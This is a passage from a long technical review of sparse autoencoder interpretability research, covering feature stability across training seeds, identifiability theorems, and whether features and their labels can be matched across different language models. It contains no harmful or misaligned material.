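The evidence is weaker in GPT-2, where the unstable features occupy the equivalent of about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the stable ones. Two runs can agree on a region that large without narrowing down any one feature very much. Gerasimov and colleagues also say that their results do not prove that every unstable feature arises in this way.

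A shared subspace could make features look more stable than they are, since any run might by chance place some direction within 46 degrees of the old one. Lim and colleagues checked this by comparing when matched features fire. The activations of matched pairs had a median correlation of 0.90 at k = 64, while the next-best candidate in the other dictionary had a correlation of at most 0.03. In their SAEs, then, features that matched in direction usually responded to the same tokens. They warn that all their runs saw the data in the same order, which probably made matching easier.

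### More data and the identifiability theorems

Perhaps the dictionaries differ only because training stopped too early. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens' worth of activations and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, a variant of Top-k, they found:

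| Tokens | Same partner in both matchings | Both cosines also above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

Reconstruction quality barely changed over the same range. One standard score measures how well the model predicts the next word when the SAE's copy replaces its real activations. With about 80 active features per token, that score was 0.979 at 5 million tokens, 0.985 at 50 million and 0.987 at 500 million. An SAE can therefore copy activations almost as well as the reference SAE while sharing very few of its features, so a good reconstruction score is not evidence that a label would survive retraining.

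Ghosh and colleagues also prove that an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data will converge on the same features as one trained on all of it, as the total grows. The proof needs four assumptions:

1. Both runs minimise the same loss.
2. The average loss on the sample approaches the average loss on all text.
3. Training comes ever closer to the lowest possible loss.
4. All dictionaries with the lowest possible loss contain the same features, apart from their order.

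The theorem's conclusion depends mainly on the last assumption, called identifiability, which the theorem does not show to hold for real SAEs. If two different dictionaries were equally good, no amount of data would determine which one to choose. Gerasimov and colleagues extended training to 10 billion tokens, and the unstable share levelled off at about 8%. A shortage of data does not seem to explain this remainder. Either the best dictionary is not unique or training does not find it. Paulo and Belrose favour the second explanation because an SAE's loss has many local minima where training can stop.

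Other theorems derive identifiability from more basic conditions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two SAEs must have nearly the same dictionary, up to order and sign, under certain conditions. These include that both SAEs reconstruct the activations with little error and that each has the best possible activations for the features it switches on. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that SAEs recover the true features uniquely when almost every input contains only one of them. By contrast, the SAEs above typically use 64 or more features per token. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) identifies the smallest sufficient set of features without assuming that their number is known. This matters because a larger dictionary can split one feature into several.

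### Why the percentages cannot be compared

The main results look as if they measure one quantity, but they do not:

| Source | Dictionaries compared | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Two seeds, Pythia 160M | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 42% shared |
| Paulo and Belrose | Two seeds, Llama 3 8B | Same rule | 30% shared |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 96 seeds, GPT-2 | Best decoder cosine at least 0.7 | Average feature returns in 75% of runs |
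| Lim and colleagues | Three seeds, Pythia 70M, k = 64 | Best decoder cosine at least 0.7 in both other runs | 64% stable |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 50 million and 500 million tokens, Gemma 2 2B | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines above 0.7 | 29% shared |

Even one set of runs can yield very different figures that someone could quote as the share of features that reappear after retraining. In the GPT-2 experiment, the average feature reappeared 75% of the time, about half of the features counted as stable, and about 90% were not classed as "unstable".

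The choice between one-to-one matching and nearest neighbours explains little of the difference. Gerasimov and colleagues tried both and got almost identical sets of matched features, and Paulo and Belrose found the same. Requiring the encoder weights to match as well could lower the figures considerably, but the studies also differ in model, layer, dictionary size, k and training time, so we can't tell how much each factor contributes.

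The two SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues compared probably started from the same random weights, so their figure of 29% does not measure the effect of a new seed. In two of the three matched pairs that they print as examples, the feature has the same index number in both dictionaries. With thousands of features, this would be a remarkable coincidence if the starting weights differed. If the weights were the same, a new seed might give a lower figure.

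Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between studies. The effects of k and training time are consistent across several studies, but the claim that SAEs are "30% reproducible" has no clear meaning without the model and the rule for counting a feature as reproduced.

### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that there is one true set of features after all, and that the instability comes mostly from dictionaries that are too small or have the wrong sparsity. They start from a postulate about f(x), the list of numbers with which a model represents a text x:

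f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

The a's are fixed directions, one for each of M atomic features. The z's are their activations, which are never negative, and at most K of them are above zero for any text. The directions must also be different enough that any combination v of up to 2K of them satisfies

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

where A is the matrix of all the directions and γ is a fixed positive number. This guarantees that the activations can be recovered from f(x). If two different sets of activations, each using at most K features, gave the same f(x), their difference would be a combination of at most 2K directions with length zero, which the condition forbids.

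The uniqueness theorem needs one more assumption, that the texts are rich enough. Every combination of K features must occur, with activations that vary freely and do not follow a few fixed patterns. Now suppose a rival dictionary, with directions that are similarly well separated, also reproduces f(x) exactly for every text. Peng and colleagues prove that:

- if the rival has M features and uses at most K at a time, it is the atomic dictionary in a different order;
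- no rival of any size can always manage with fewer than K features at a time;
- a rival with fewer than M features must sometimes use at least 2K.

With 100,000 atoms and K = 64, removing one feature from the dictionary would force some text to use at least 128 features. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with someone who saves a word by merging "tree" and "sidewalk" into "sidewalktree". To describe a tree alone, that person needs another word that means "no sidewalk". The theorem does not rule out dictionaries with more than M features that use K or more at a time.

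The theorem does not show that atoms exist. Peng and colleagues remark that its conclusion is so strong that it could count as evidence against the postulate. The assumptions are also demanding, because real text will never contain every combination of 64 concepts and real SAEs do not reproduce activations exactly.

A further theorem, the recovery principle, covers dictionaries that are too small and only approximately right. Let pᵢ be the share of texts in which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms except the m most common. A dictionary of m features whose loss is within a constant factor of the best possible must contain a close match to every atom for which

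pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m. This requires that the SAE uses the right K and that no atom is almost always accompanied by another. So as dictionaries grow, they should keep the common atoms they already have and add rarer ones.

The guarantee is modest. If an atom's frequency falls as the inverse square of its rank, the number of guaranteed atoms grows only as the square root of the dictionary size m, so quadrupling the dictionary only doubles that number. Success well above the guaranteed level would support the general picture but would not test the formula.

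Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on about 90 million texts.

The first prediction is that features in small dictionaries persist in larger ones. In a dictionary of 4,096 features, 73% of the features in one model and 69% in the other had a match in all five larger dictionaries. When the researchers matched features by their activations instead of their directions, the figures were 60% and 66%.

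They also predicted that SAEs trained on different text would share features common in both. Between 26% and 59% of features matched across pairs of training sets. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the match was 0% in most comparisons and never above 15%. Similarity between the training sets therefore probably doesn't explain all of the agreement.

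The last prediction concerns splitting and absorption, in which specific features take over cases from a general one. If the atomic theory is right, the general feature should return once the dictionary is large enough. In one model, a dictionary of 512 features had one for words starting with "a" that activated on 96% of words starting with "ab". At 2,048 features, the best "a" feature activated on only 24% of the "ab" words, and a separate "ab" feature activated on 87%. At 131,072 features, the "a" feature was back to 95%. But the dip also disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use as many active features as the largest, so the cause may be sparsity more than size.

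Their own seed test is less clear-cut. Dictionaries trained from two seeds shared 92% of their features at a size of 512, 87% at 4,096 and 54% at 32,768. The share falls as dictionaries grow, as Paulo and Belrose found, but the number of shared features rises from 470 to 3,564 and then to 17,856. If the atomic theory is right, larger dictionaries are finding more atoms, including rare ones that they don't yet find consistently. A sceptic can point out that nearly half the features in the largest dictionary depend on the seed.

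All of this evidence comes from embedding models. Most of the evidence of instability comes from the internal activations of language models, which Peng and colleagues name as the natural next place to test the theory.

### The case against a single set of features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) define a canonical set of features as one that is unique and complete, and whose features cannot be divided further. They argue that SAEs of any size fail to find such a set.

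One test of completeness added features from a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 features to one of 768. Features with no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstruction, so it had been missing information. One of these responded to "make sure", and its nearest neighbour in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. This fits the atomic theory, since small dictionaries should lack the rarer atoms.

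Their evidence on divisibility is harder to accommodate. They trained a second SAE on the feature directions from a dictionary of 49,152 features, to see whether those directions were sums of simpler ones. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given the labels of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so these breakdowns are far from complete.

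Leask and colleagues attribute compound features to the pressure for sparsity. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and each shape, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, and use only one at a time. On this account, larger dictionaries would contain more compounds. Peng and colleagues instead expect compounds, which they call molecules, to form in small dictionaries and break up into atoms in large ones.

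The two groups used different sparsity settings, which may explain the disagreement. The GPT-2 dictionaries had about 35 to 44 active features per token at every size from 768 to 98,304. Peng and colleagues raised the number from 32 to 128 as their dictionaries grew, and regard compounds in large dictionaries as a sign that too few features were allowed to be active.

If the true K is unknown, this defence allows any failed match to be blamed on a wrong k, much as Berthelot reclassified inconvenient parts of a reaction as physical. In language models, letting more features be active makes dictionaries less stable. In the GPT-2 experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, raising k from 32 to 80 increased the unstable share from 5% to 12% and cut the stable share from 62% to 50%. A defender of atoms can answer that k had gone past K. Peng and colleagues mention a proposal that would settle k before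 anyone matched any features, by choosing the sparsity at which the learned directions are least correlated.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, question whether single directions are the right units. In Llama 3.1 8B, representations of the days of the week form a loop, and those of years, colours and temperatures also lie on smooth curves or surfaces, called manifolds. An SAE could represent a manifold with a few features that together span the space containing it, or with many features that each respond to one part of it. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs mix the two, using more features than necessary. Many SAEs represented years with some features that fired on every tenth year, tracking the last digit, and others that tracked the decade.

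If several ways of dividing up a curve are equally good, SAEs trained with different seeds should divide it differently. Bhalla and colleagues offer this explanation for unstable dictionaries, but their main experiments vary the SAE's design, size and sparsity, not its seed. Peng and colleagues reply that atoms could produce the same shapes if they tend to be active together, and they show small groups of features that reproduce the curves for dates and colours. Finding a loop is therefore consistent with both views.

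The two views disagree about what should happen to the features that don't return after retraining. If atoms exist, a larger dictionary with the right sparsity should split an unstable group into separate features that return with every seed. If the group covers a curve with no preferred division, its features should keep changing between seeds at any dictionary size, and only the space they span together should return. An experimenter could test this by choosing k in advance, identifying the unstable features in a small dictionary, and following the text that activates them through larger dictionaries, with several seeds at each size.

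## Looking for the same feature in other models

Knowing how often a feature reappears after retraining gives researchers a baseline for the harder task of finding its counterpart in a different model. Many researchers expect such counterparts to exist. In 2020, Olah and colleagues made three speculative claims about neural networks, which *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) summarises: features are the basic units of a network, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in many different models. Researchers call the last claim universality. Gurnee and colleagues write that if it is largely true, it might be possible to compile a kind of periodic table of circuits and look up the parts of each new model in it. If it is false, detailed labelling by hand makes less sense, because it has to start again with every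 model.

In 2024, Huh and colleagues went further and proposed that networks converge on one representation of the world as they grow and train on more data, whether they learn from text, images or sound. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis.

### Similar geometry without matching features

The evidence for the Platonic hypothesis came from comparing neighbours. An image model processes the pictures from n picture-caption pairs, and a language model processes the captions. In each model, a pair's neighbours are the k other pairs with the closest activations. The score is the share of neighbours that the two models have in common, averaged over all pairs.

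*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) shows how coarse this test was. The original study used 1,024 image-text pairs from Wikipedia and compared the ten nearest neighbours of each. An image model and a language model scored 0.135, against about 0.01 for chance. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the score fell to 0.008. It stayed stable only if the number of neighbours grew with the collection, so that it always covered the nearest 1%. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be any other vehicle, because nothing closer is available. In a larger one, the image model's nearest neighbours are cars in the same pose, while the language model's are captions about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

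Labels transfer more easily between two language models. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections. In another test, six language models from different families read descriptions of pictures, and their similarity rankings within a single category correlated at 0.94 to 0.98.

However, even a perfect geometry score would not show that a labelled neuron has a counterpart in another model. Suppose the 4,096 neurons in one layer are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and a second model has the same activations, but rotated. Rotation preserves the distances and angles between texts, so every text keeps the same neighbours and the score is 1. But some rotations spread each original neuron evenly over all 4,096 new ones, so the correlation between any original neuron and any new one is only 1/64 (about 0.016) in absolute value.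 A neuron that responded to citations in the first model would then have no single counterpart in the second.

Rotation doesn't stop SAEs from finding features, because they can learn directions that point anywhere. But even with SAEs, geometry isn't a reliable guide to features, since two SAEs trained on identical activations shared fewer than half their features in Paulo and Belrose's tests. Researchers have to look for a particular feature to find out whether it has a counterpart in another model.

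### Correlating neurons on the same inputs

The method that assumes the least is to give two networks the same inputs and correlate their neurons' activations. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) did this with four image-recognition networks that differed only in their random starting weights and were almost equally accurate (58.65% to 58.84%). For each neuron in one network, Li and colleagues found the most correlated neuron in the same layer of another. They also computed the best one-to-one matching.

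In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. The two methods chose the same partner for most neurons, but where they differed, the one-to-one partner often had a much weaker correlation. Li and colleagues suggest that networks may use different numbers of neurons for the same job. If one network represents human faces with six neurons and another with five, one-to-one matching pairs the sixth with an almost unrelated neuron, even though both networks represent faces. They also found that small groups of neurons spanned subspaces common to several networks, while the individual directions within those subspaces differed. Gerasimov and colleagues later found the same pattern among the unstable features of retrained SAEs.

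*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) used a different criterion and got a less encouraging result. It looked for small groups of neurons that matched each other within a set tolerance and found almost none, even in layers close to the input or output. Layers near the output were still similar as a whole, which the paper attributes to the outputs they had to produce.

Gurnee and colleagues brought the method to language models. They took five copies of GPT-2 trained from different seeds, ran 100 million tokens through each, and correlated every neuron in one copy with every neuron in the others. With so many candidates, some high correlations will occur by luck, so they also measured the best correlation with a randomly rotated version of each layer. A neuron's score, its excess correlation, is

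average over the other models of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation after rotation)

They called a neuron universal if this exceeded 0.5, a cut-off they acknowledged was arbitrary. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed, compared with about 1.3% in Pythia 160M and about 4.2% in the small GPT-2.

The neurons that passed usually had a clear interpretation. Some responded to a single letter and to tokens beginning with it, one to the token after a comma, and one to medical text. Most were usually inactive and occasionally very active, as expected of a neuron that detects one thing. Gurnee and colleagues chose favourable conditions, with the same architecture and training data, to get a rough bound on how many neurons would still match after larger changes. If 95% or more of neurons have no close counterpart when only the seed changes, copying neuron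 labels to a model from another developer is unlikely to work.

Correlation requires both networks to process the same inputs. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) avoid this requirement in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* by comparing the images that activate each neuron most strongly. They have a separate model turn each image into a list of numbers, then average the lists for each neuron. Two neurons match if their averages point in similar directions. This makes very different networks comparable, but the match depends on which images the separate model represents as similar. The method also uses only the strongest activations, which misled people interpreting BERT's neurons.

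### Matching separately trained dictionaries

Correlating SAE features finds far more matches than correlating neurons, but it assumes more, because the result depends on two SAEs as well as two models. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia 160M with Mamba, a language model of similar size that has no attention heads and carries information forward in a running state. Both models had the same training data and divided text into the same tokens. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE on every layer of each model, ran a million tokens through both, and recorded each Pythia feature's highest correlation with any Mamba feature.

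They ran two further comparisons to separate the effect of architecture from the effects of retraining:

| Pythia features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba features | 0.74 |
| Features of a Pythia trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| Features of new SAEs on the same Pythia | 0.81 |

Most of the disagreement between Pythia and Mamba therefore appears even when researchers only retrain the SAE with a new seed. Changing the architecture as well lowers the correlation by only another 0.02. The comparison slightly favors Mamba, which has twice as many layers and so twice as many candidates for each best match. Still, the correlations between the two models' neurons were close to zero, so the SAEs clearly revealed similarities that the neurons did not.

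More than 30% of Pythia features matched a Mamba feature with a correlation above 0.95. Wang and colleagues inspected the pairs and found that the closest matches were mostly simple features that fire on one token, such as a particular suffix or punctuation mark. Features for more complex patterns usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, often because the two features shared a theme but responded most strongly to different examples. Pairs with very low correlations were mostly uninterpretable.

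A legal citation is a complex pattern by this standard, so its feature would probably fall in the middle range. For rare features that are either on or off and fire equally often, the correlation roughly equals the share of firings they have in common. If feature 4,217 fired on exactly the right 1,000 tokens in a million, a partner with a correlation of 0.6 would fire on 600 of them and on 400 others. Its precision and recall as a citation detector would both be 60%, well below the 90% standard. Real activations vary in strength, so a low correlation doesn't always mean the features fire on different tokens. Either way, the partner needs its own test against the librarian's marks.

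*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) tests whether matched features are arranged similarly in two models, so that, for instance, features for months have the same relations to one another in both. This is a weaker condition than the features being identical. Lan and colleagues paired each feature with its most correlated counterpart, then discarded pairs that responded mainly to spaces or punctuation, pairs with no top token in common, and cases where several features had the same partner. Typically about 20% of pairs remained. For one pair of middle layers in the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, the remaining features scored 0.70 on a measure of linear alignment, compared with 0.009 when the same features were paired at random.

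The result shows that the pairings are informative. It doesn't show that the two dictionaries are alike, because the filters had already removed about 80% of the pairs. Some of the discarded features may have matched each other well on punctuation, so the 80% isn't a failure rate for labels either. Lan and colleagues also found that one kind of similarity can be high when the other is low. In some layers, pairs with an average activation correlation of about 0.6 had an alignment score of only about 0.03.

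Their test text was only 22,500 tokens long for the Gemma models. If one token in a thousand belonged to a legal citation, the correlation for a citation feature would depend on about 22 tokens. The method also correlates activations token by token, so it only works for models that divide text into tokens in the same way.

### Crosscoders and features found in only one model

Researchers can avoid matching by training one dictionary on several models at once. A crosscoder is an SAE that takes the activations of two models on the same text and reconstructs both from one list of features. Each feature has one vector for model A and another for model B. If the vector for B is close to zero, the feature contributes almost nothing to the reconstruction of B's activations and seems to belong to A alone.

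In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) used this method to look for differences between models from different developers. Ordinary crosscoders are biased towards shared features, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations lowers the loss more than a feature that helps with only one model's. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved 5% of the dictionary for each model and prevented those features from contributing to the other model's reconstruction.

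In a comparison of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, one of the features reserved for Qwen concerned alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Raising its activation made Qwen produce propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and lowering it made Qwen answer more truthfully. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. In a second comparison, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had a feature that controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text.

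Because the crosscoder reserves 5% of its features for each model, it will produce "exclusive" features even if the models hardly differ. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore checked exclusivity another way. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate the feature's direction, and raised the feature's activation in both models. A language model then rated how similar the effects were. The Qwen and Llama features both got the maximum score for exclusivity.

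Other evidence is mixed. In artificial data with known answers, reserving features for a single model found more of the truly exclusive concepts but generally also produced more false alarms, including shared concepts that appeared to belong to one model. In the real models, most of the "exclusive" features matched no meaningful difference in behaviour. When Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the crosscoder with three random seeds, the Communist Party feature appeared in all three runs and the American exceptionalism feature in two.

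A feature of this kind looks like a counterexample to the claim that every model has a feature for a given concept. However, Jiralerspong and Bricken use "exclusive" to describe the representation, so Llama may well have the concept of alignment with the Communist Party without having a single direction that corresponds to Qwen's. The information could be spread over several Llama features or stored in a way that no linear map can reach. The lack of a single corresponding direction would still count against copying Qwen's label to one Llama feature.

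### SharedSAE

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained a single dictionary for four language models from different developers: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with between 1 and 2 billion parameters. The models divide text into tokens differently. For example, "1989" may be a single token in one model but split into "198" and "9" in another. An alignment program therefore cuts the text into the shortest stretches that end at a token boundary in all four models, and takes each model's activations at the end of each stretch.

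Every model has its own encoder and decoder, but feature 8,319 is meant to be the same feature in all of them. Training works as follows:

1. Each encoder computes activations for all 32,768 features.
2. The program rescales each model's activations so that no model dominates, adds them up, and keeps the 128 features with the highest totals.
3. Each decoder rebuilds its own model's activations from those 128 features. It must also rebuild them from the feature activations that the other three models produced.
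4. Half the time, one model chosen at random picks the 128 features by itself, so that each encoder learns to work without the others.

After training, Ognev and colleagues ran each model alone and compared the results with four separately trained SAEs, whose features they matched afterwards by correlation:

| Measure | SharedSAE | Separate SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the activations' variation explained, mean of four models | 0.803 | 0.831 |
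| Median correlation of a feature between two models | 0.785 | 0.428 |
| Strongest 50 positions in common, median | 31.5 | 13.5 |

The shared dictionary keeps 96.6% of the explained variation, and its features have cross-model correlations 1.8 times as high as those of the separate SAEs. The comparison favored the separate SAEs, because each feature was paired with whichever feature in the other model correlated best with it, even if that feature already had a partner. Their correlation of 0.428 is not comparable with the 0.74 that Wang and colleagues reported, because that study averaged over features, searched all layers, and used two models with the same tokens and training data.

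New models can also be added to the dictionary. Ognev and colleagues froze it, along with the original models' encoders and decoders, and trained only an encoder and decoder for the new model. When they left out each of the four models in turn and added it afterwards, the explained variation for the added model averaged 97.9% of what its own SAE achieved. The figure was 97.2% for Qwen3.5-2B, which uses a different kind of attention in most of its layers, and 101% for Hunyuan-1.8B, whose developer had no model in the original four. The added models' features correlated with those of the original models about as well as the original models' features did with one another.

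### Do the labels carry over?

Ognev and colleagues sampled 100 features and had a language model write one label for each, based on text that activated it across the four models. They scored the labels with the four FADE measures and treated a label as clear if its clarity was at least 0.9.

| Labels tested | Share kept | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
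| Shared labels, in models where they are clear | 10.6% | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Shared labels clear in at least one model, in all four | 17.2% | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Separate SAEs, in models where the labels are clear | 4.1–10.2% | 0.95–0.98 | 0.56–0.63 | 0.37–0.45 | 0.32–0.41 |

The scores in the second row are only modestly lower than those in the first, but they somewhat overstate how well the labels transfer, because they include the model in which the label was already clear. The more serious limitation is that more than four fifths of the sampled features had no shared label that was clear in any model (see the "share kept" column). Separate SAEs did no better under the same procedure, which suggests that much of the problem comes from automatic labelling or from SAE features generally.

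The first two percentages also give a rough transfer rate, which Ognev and colleagues do not calculate. If both describe the same sample, about 17 features had a label that was clear in at least one model, and each of those labels was clear in about 2.5 of the four models on average. If we count one of those models as the label's home model, the label is also clear in about 1.5 of the other three, or roughly half. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on so few labels, and clarity is just one of the tests that a label should pass.

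Labels written separately for each model can disagree. One feature was labelled "should" in three models and "should fragment" in the fourth. Another was described as "marijuana or drug" in Llama and Gemma but "food or drug-related terms" in OLMo. For a third, three of the labels described fragments of capitalised words, while the Llama label described "class or gourmet".

Ognev and colleagues found much better agreement for 90 features that they had chosen because all four models used them and their activations correlated well. A labeller described each feature once per model, without seeing the other descriptions. For 88 of the 90 features, all four descriptions named the same concept. A label can evidently hold in several models, but we can infer little about a typical feature from this result, because the selection favoured features that were likely to agree.

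The features match less closely across models in what they do. Clarity, responsiveness and purity scores had correlations of about 0.9 between models, so a feature that was easy to label in one model tended to be easy to label in another. For faithfulness, the measure that depends on intervention, the correlation was only 0.37 using shared labels and 0.46 using the clearest label from a single model. A separate score for a feature's effect on the output had a correlation of 0.48.

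In another test, Ognev and colleagues raised the activation of each of 280 features and listed the 30 tokens that became most probable. The lists for the same feature in two models typically shared 19% of their tokens, compared with none for mismatched features. This understates the agreement, because two lists can contain different words for the same concept. For example, a feature for layers of rock made "sedimentary" more probable in Gemma and Chinese equivalents more probable in Qwen.

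They also tried steering all four models with 12 features. At twice its usual strength, the feature for layers of rock steered every model towards that topic. Features that detected month names or the years in citations had no such effect in any model at any strength. The law firm could use a feature like the one for citation years to find citations, but it should not expect to suppress invented ones by switching the feature off.

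### Whether training imposes the agreement

Since the loss rewards the four models for using the same features, high correlations may only show that training worked. Ognev and colleagues accept that training optimises two of their criteria: selecting the same features and giving them correlated activations. But they argue that training did not use the labels, so agreement in meaning was not built in. They also rely on measurements in which each model selects its features independently. This matters because SPARC, an earlier shared dictionary, had a median correlation of 0.94 when the models selected features together and zero when each selected them independently.

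In a smaller early experiment, removing the requirement that models rebuild one another's activations lowered the correlation from 0.87 to 0.70 and the overlap among the strongest positions from 20 to 10 out of 50. That requirement therefore accounts for part of the agreement. The models still had to use a common set of features during training, so the remaining correlation of 0.70 also arose under some pressure to agree.

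The objection still applies when a new model is attached, because training pushed the new model's encoder to match the existing features. Ognev and colleagues think it does not, because those features were frozen and could not adjust to the new model. Better evidence comes from another method they included for comparison, in which they fitted a linear map from the new model's activations to Qwen3's and then used Qwen3's existing encoder. The map was trained only to predict Qwen3's activations, so no loss rewarded agreement between features. With Gemma as the new model, its features still had a median correlation of 0.72 with those of the other two original models, although the reconstruction was much poorer.

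This makes it hard to dismiss the agreement as a product of the loss. But Wang and colleagues matched separate SAEs, which tests whether each model's own dictionary contains the feature. A shared encoder works more like a linear probe, since training can search each model for whatever direction best tracks a common pattern. Its success shows that the pattern is readable in all four models, but not that an SAE trained on one of them alone would have found it, or that it functions as a unit within the model.

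The four models may also agree because they are given the same text. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs can extract well-labelled word features even from networks with random weights. Training a shared dictionary on random networks would show how much correlation the words alone can produce. But single words can't fully explain the agreement in SharedSAE, because the most common token accounts for only 12% of a typical feature's 50 strongest positions. The agreement also held on Wikipedia articles not used to train the dictionary, where the median correlation was 0.72.

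### Why a chain of matches can break

Suppose a label is carried from model A to model B, and later from B to C. If the features in A and B have a correlation of 0.7, and so do those in B and C, the correlation between A and C must lie in the range

r_AB × r_BC ± √((1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_BC²))

With both correlations at 0.7, this is 0.49 ± 0.51, so the correlation between the features in A and C could be anywhere from −0.02 to 1.

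Split features can produce nearly the worst case. Suppose a million tokens include 500 from citations of court cases and 500 from citations of statutes. Model A's feature fires only on the cases, model B's on both, and model C's only on the statutes. The correlation is 0.71 between A and B and between B and C, but essentially zero between A and C. Someone who copied the label "court case" from A to B and then to C would attach it to a feature that never fires on court cases.

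Higher correlations help, but the guarantee weakens with each added link. Two links of 0.9 guarantee a correlation of at least 0.62 between the ends, and guaranteeing 0.7 takes two links of about 0.92. Five links of 0.95 no longer guarantee a positive correlation. These are worst cases, and most chains will do better, but we can only tell which ones by comparing the ends directly.

Equality of temperature does not have this problem. By the zeroth law, if each object in a chain has the same temperature as the next, the first and last also have the same temperature. Small thermometer errors can add up along the chain, but a better thermometer reduces them. A correlation of 0.7 between two features reflects a real difference between them, not a measurement error, so running another billion tokens through both models would only measure that difference more precisely.

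A shared dictionary provides a common standard for comparing models, as a thermometer does for comparing how hot objects are. Sharing an index number is also transitive, since features numbered 8,319 in models A, B and C all have the same number. But features with the same number may respond to different text, and agreement with the standard is only partial. If features in two new models each correlate at 0.785 with the same feature in the original model, their correlation with each other could be as low as 0.23.

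## Testing whether matched features do the same work

Most matching methods so far compare when two features are active. Nagel's derivability condition requires more of a bridge law. If we put the feature in the concept's place, the concept's laws must still follow. Some of those laws describe what happens when something changes. Heating a gas in a sealed box raises its pressure, so raising any quantity that we identify with temperature must raise the pressure too. Similarly, if switching off feature 4,217 after "410 U.S." makes a page number less probable in the home model, switching off its partner should do the same in the target model.

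Features whose activations correlate across models do not necessarily do the same work. A feature can respond to citations as a by-product of other processing while different parts of the model determine what comes next. Ognev and colleagues trained a dictionary called SharedSAE on four models. Its features agreed much less across models in their effects than in how well their labels fitted.

### One product, two models

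Suppose two tiny models each receive two numbers, a and b, and output their product. Model A computes u = a × b in an internal unit and then outputs u. Model B keeps a and b in separate units and multiplies them only at the output. Given 2 and 3, both models output 6, and because their outputs match for every other pair of inputs too, comparing outputs cannot distinguish them.

Interventions tell the two models apart. If we set u to 1 in model A, the output is 1 whatever the inputs were. In model B, with inputs 2 and 3, setting the first unit to 1 gives an output of 3, and setting the second unit to 1 gives 2. We could force an output of 1 by setting the first unit to 1/3, but the value needed depends on b. Setting both units to 1 also works, but that means intervening on two units. The label "product" therefore fits the unit u in model A but no single unit in model B.

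A search by correlation could miss this. If a and b are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, u has a correlation of about 0.65 with each unit of model B, which is within the range Wang and colleagues found for SAE features with complex patterns in Pythia and Mamba. Someone who accepted the match and copied the label would discover the mistake when they set the unit to 1.

### Causal abstraction

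Causal abstraction, the method that Sutter and colleagues examined, turns this kind of comparison into a general test. A researcher writes down an algorithm with named variables, such as "compute u, then output u", and a map τ that translates states of the network into values of those variables. Let i(s) be the state that results from making intervention i in state s and letting the computation run on, and let i* be the corresponding intervention in the algorithm. The map must satisfy

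τ(i(s)) = i*(τ(s))

In words, intervening and then translating must give the same result as translating and then intervening. Mathematicians say that such a diagram commutes.

A box of helium at 300 K passes this test. If we add enough heat to raise the atoms' mean kinetic energy by 10%, then convert the new energy into a temperature with ē = (3/2)kT, we get 330 K. If we convert the initial energy first, then use thermodynamics to predict the effect of the same amount of heat, we also get 330 K. The conduction electrons in a copper wire fail the test because heating the wire hardly changes their mean kinetic energy.

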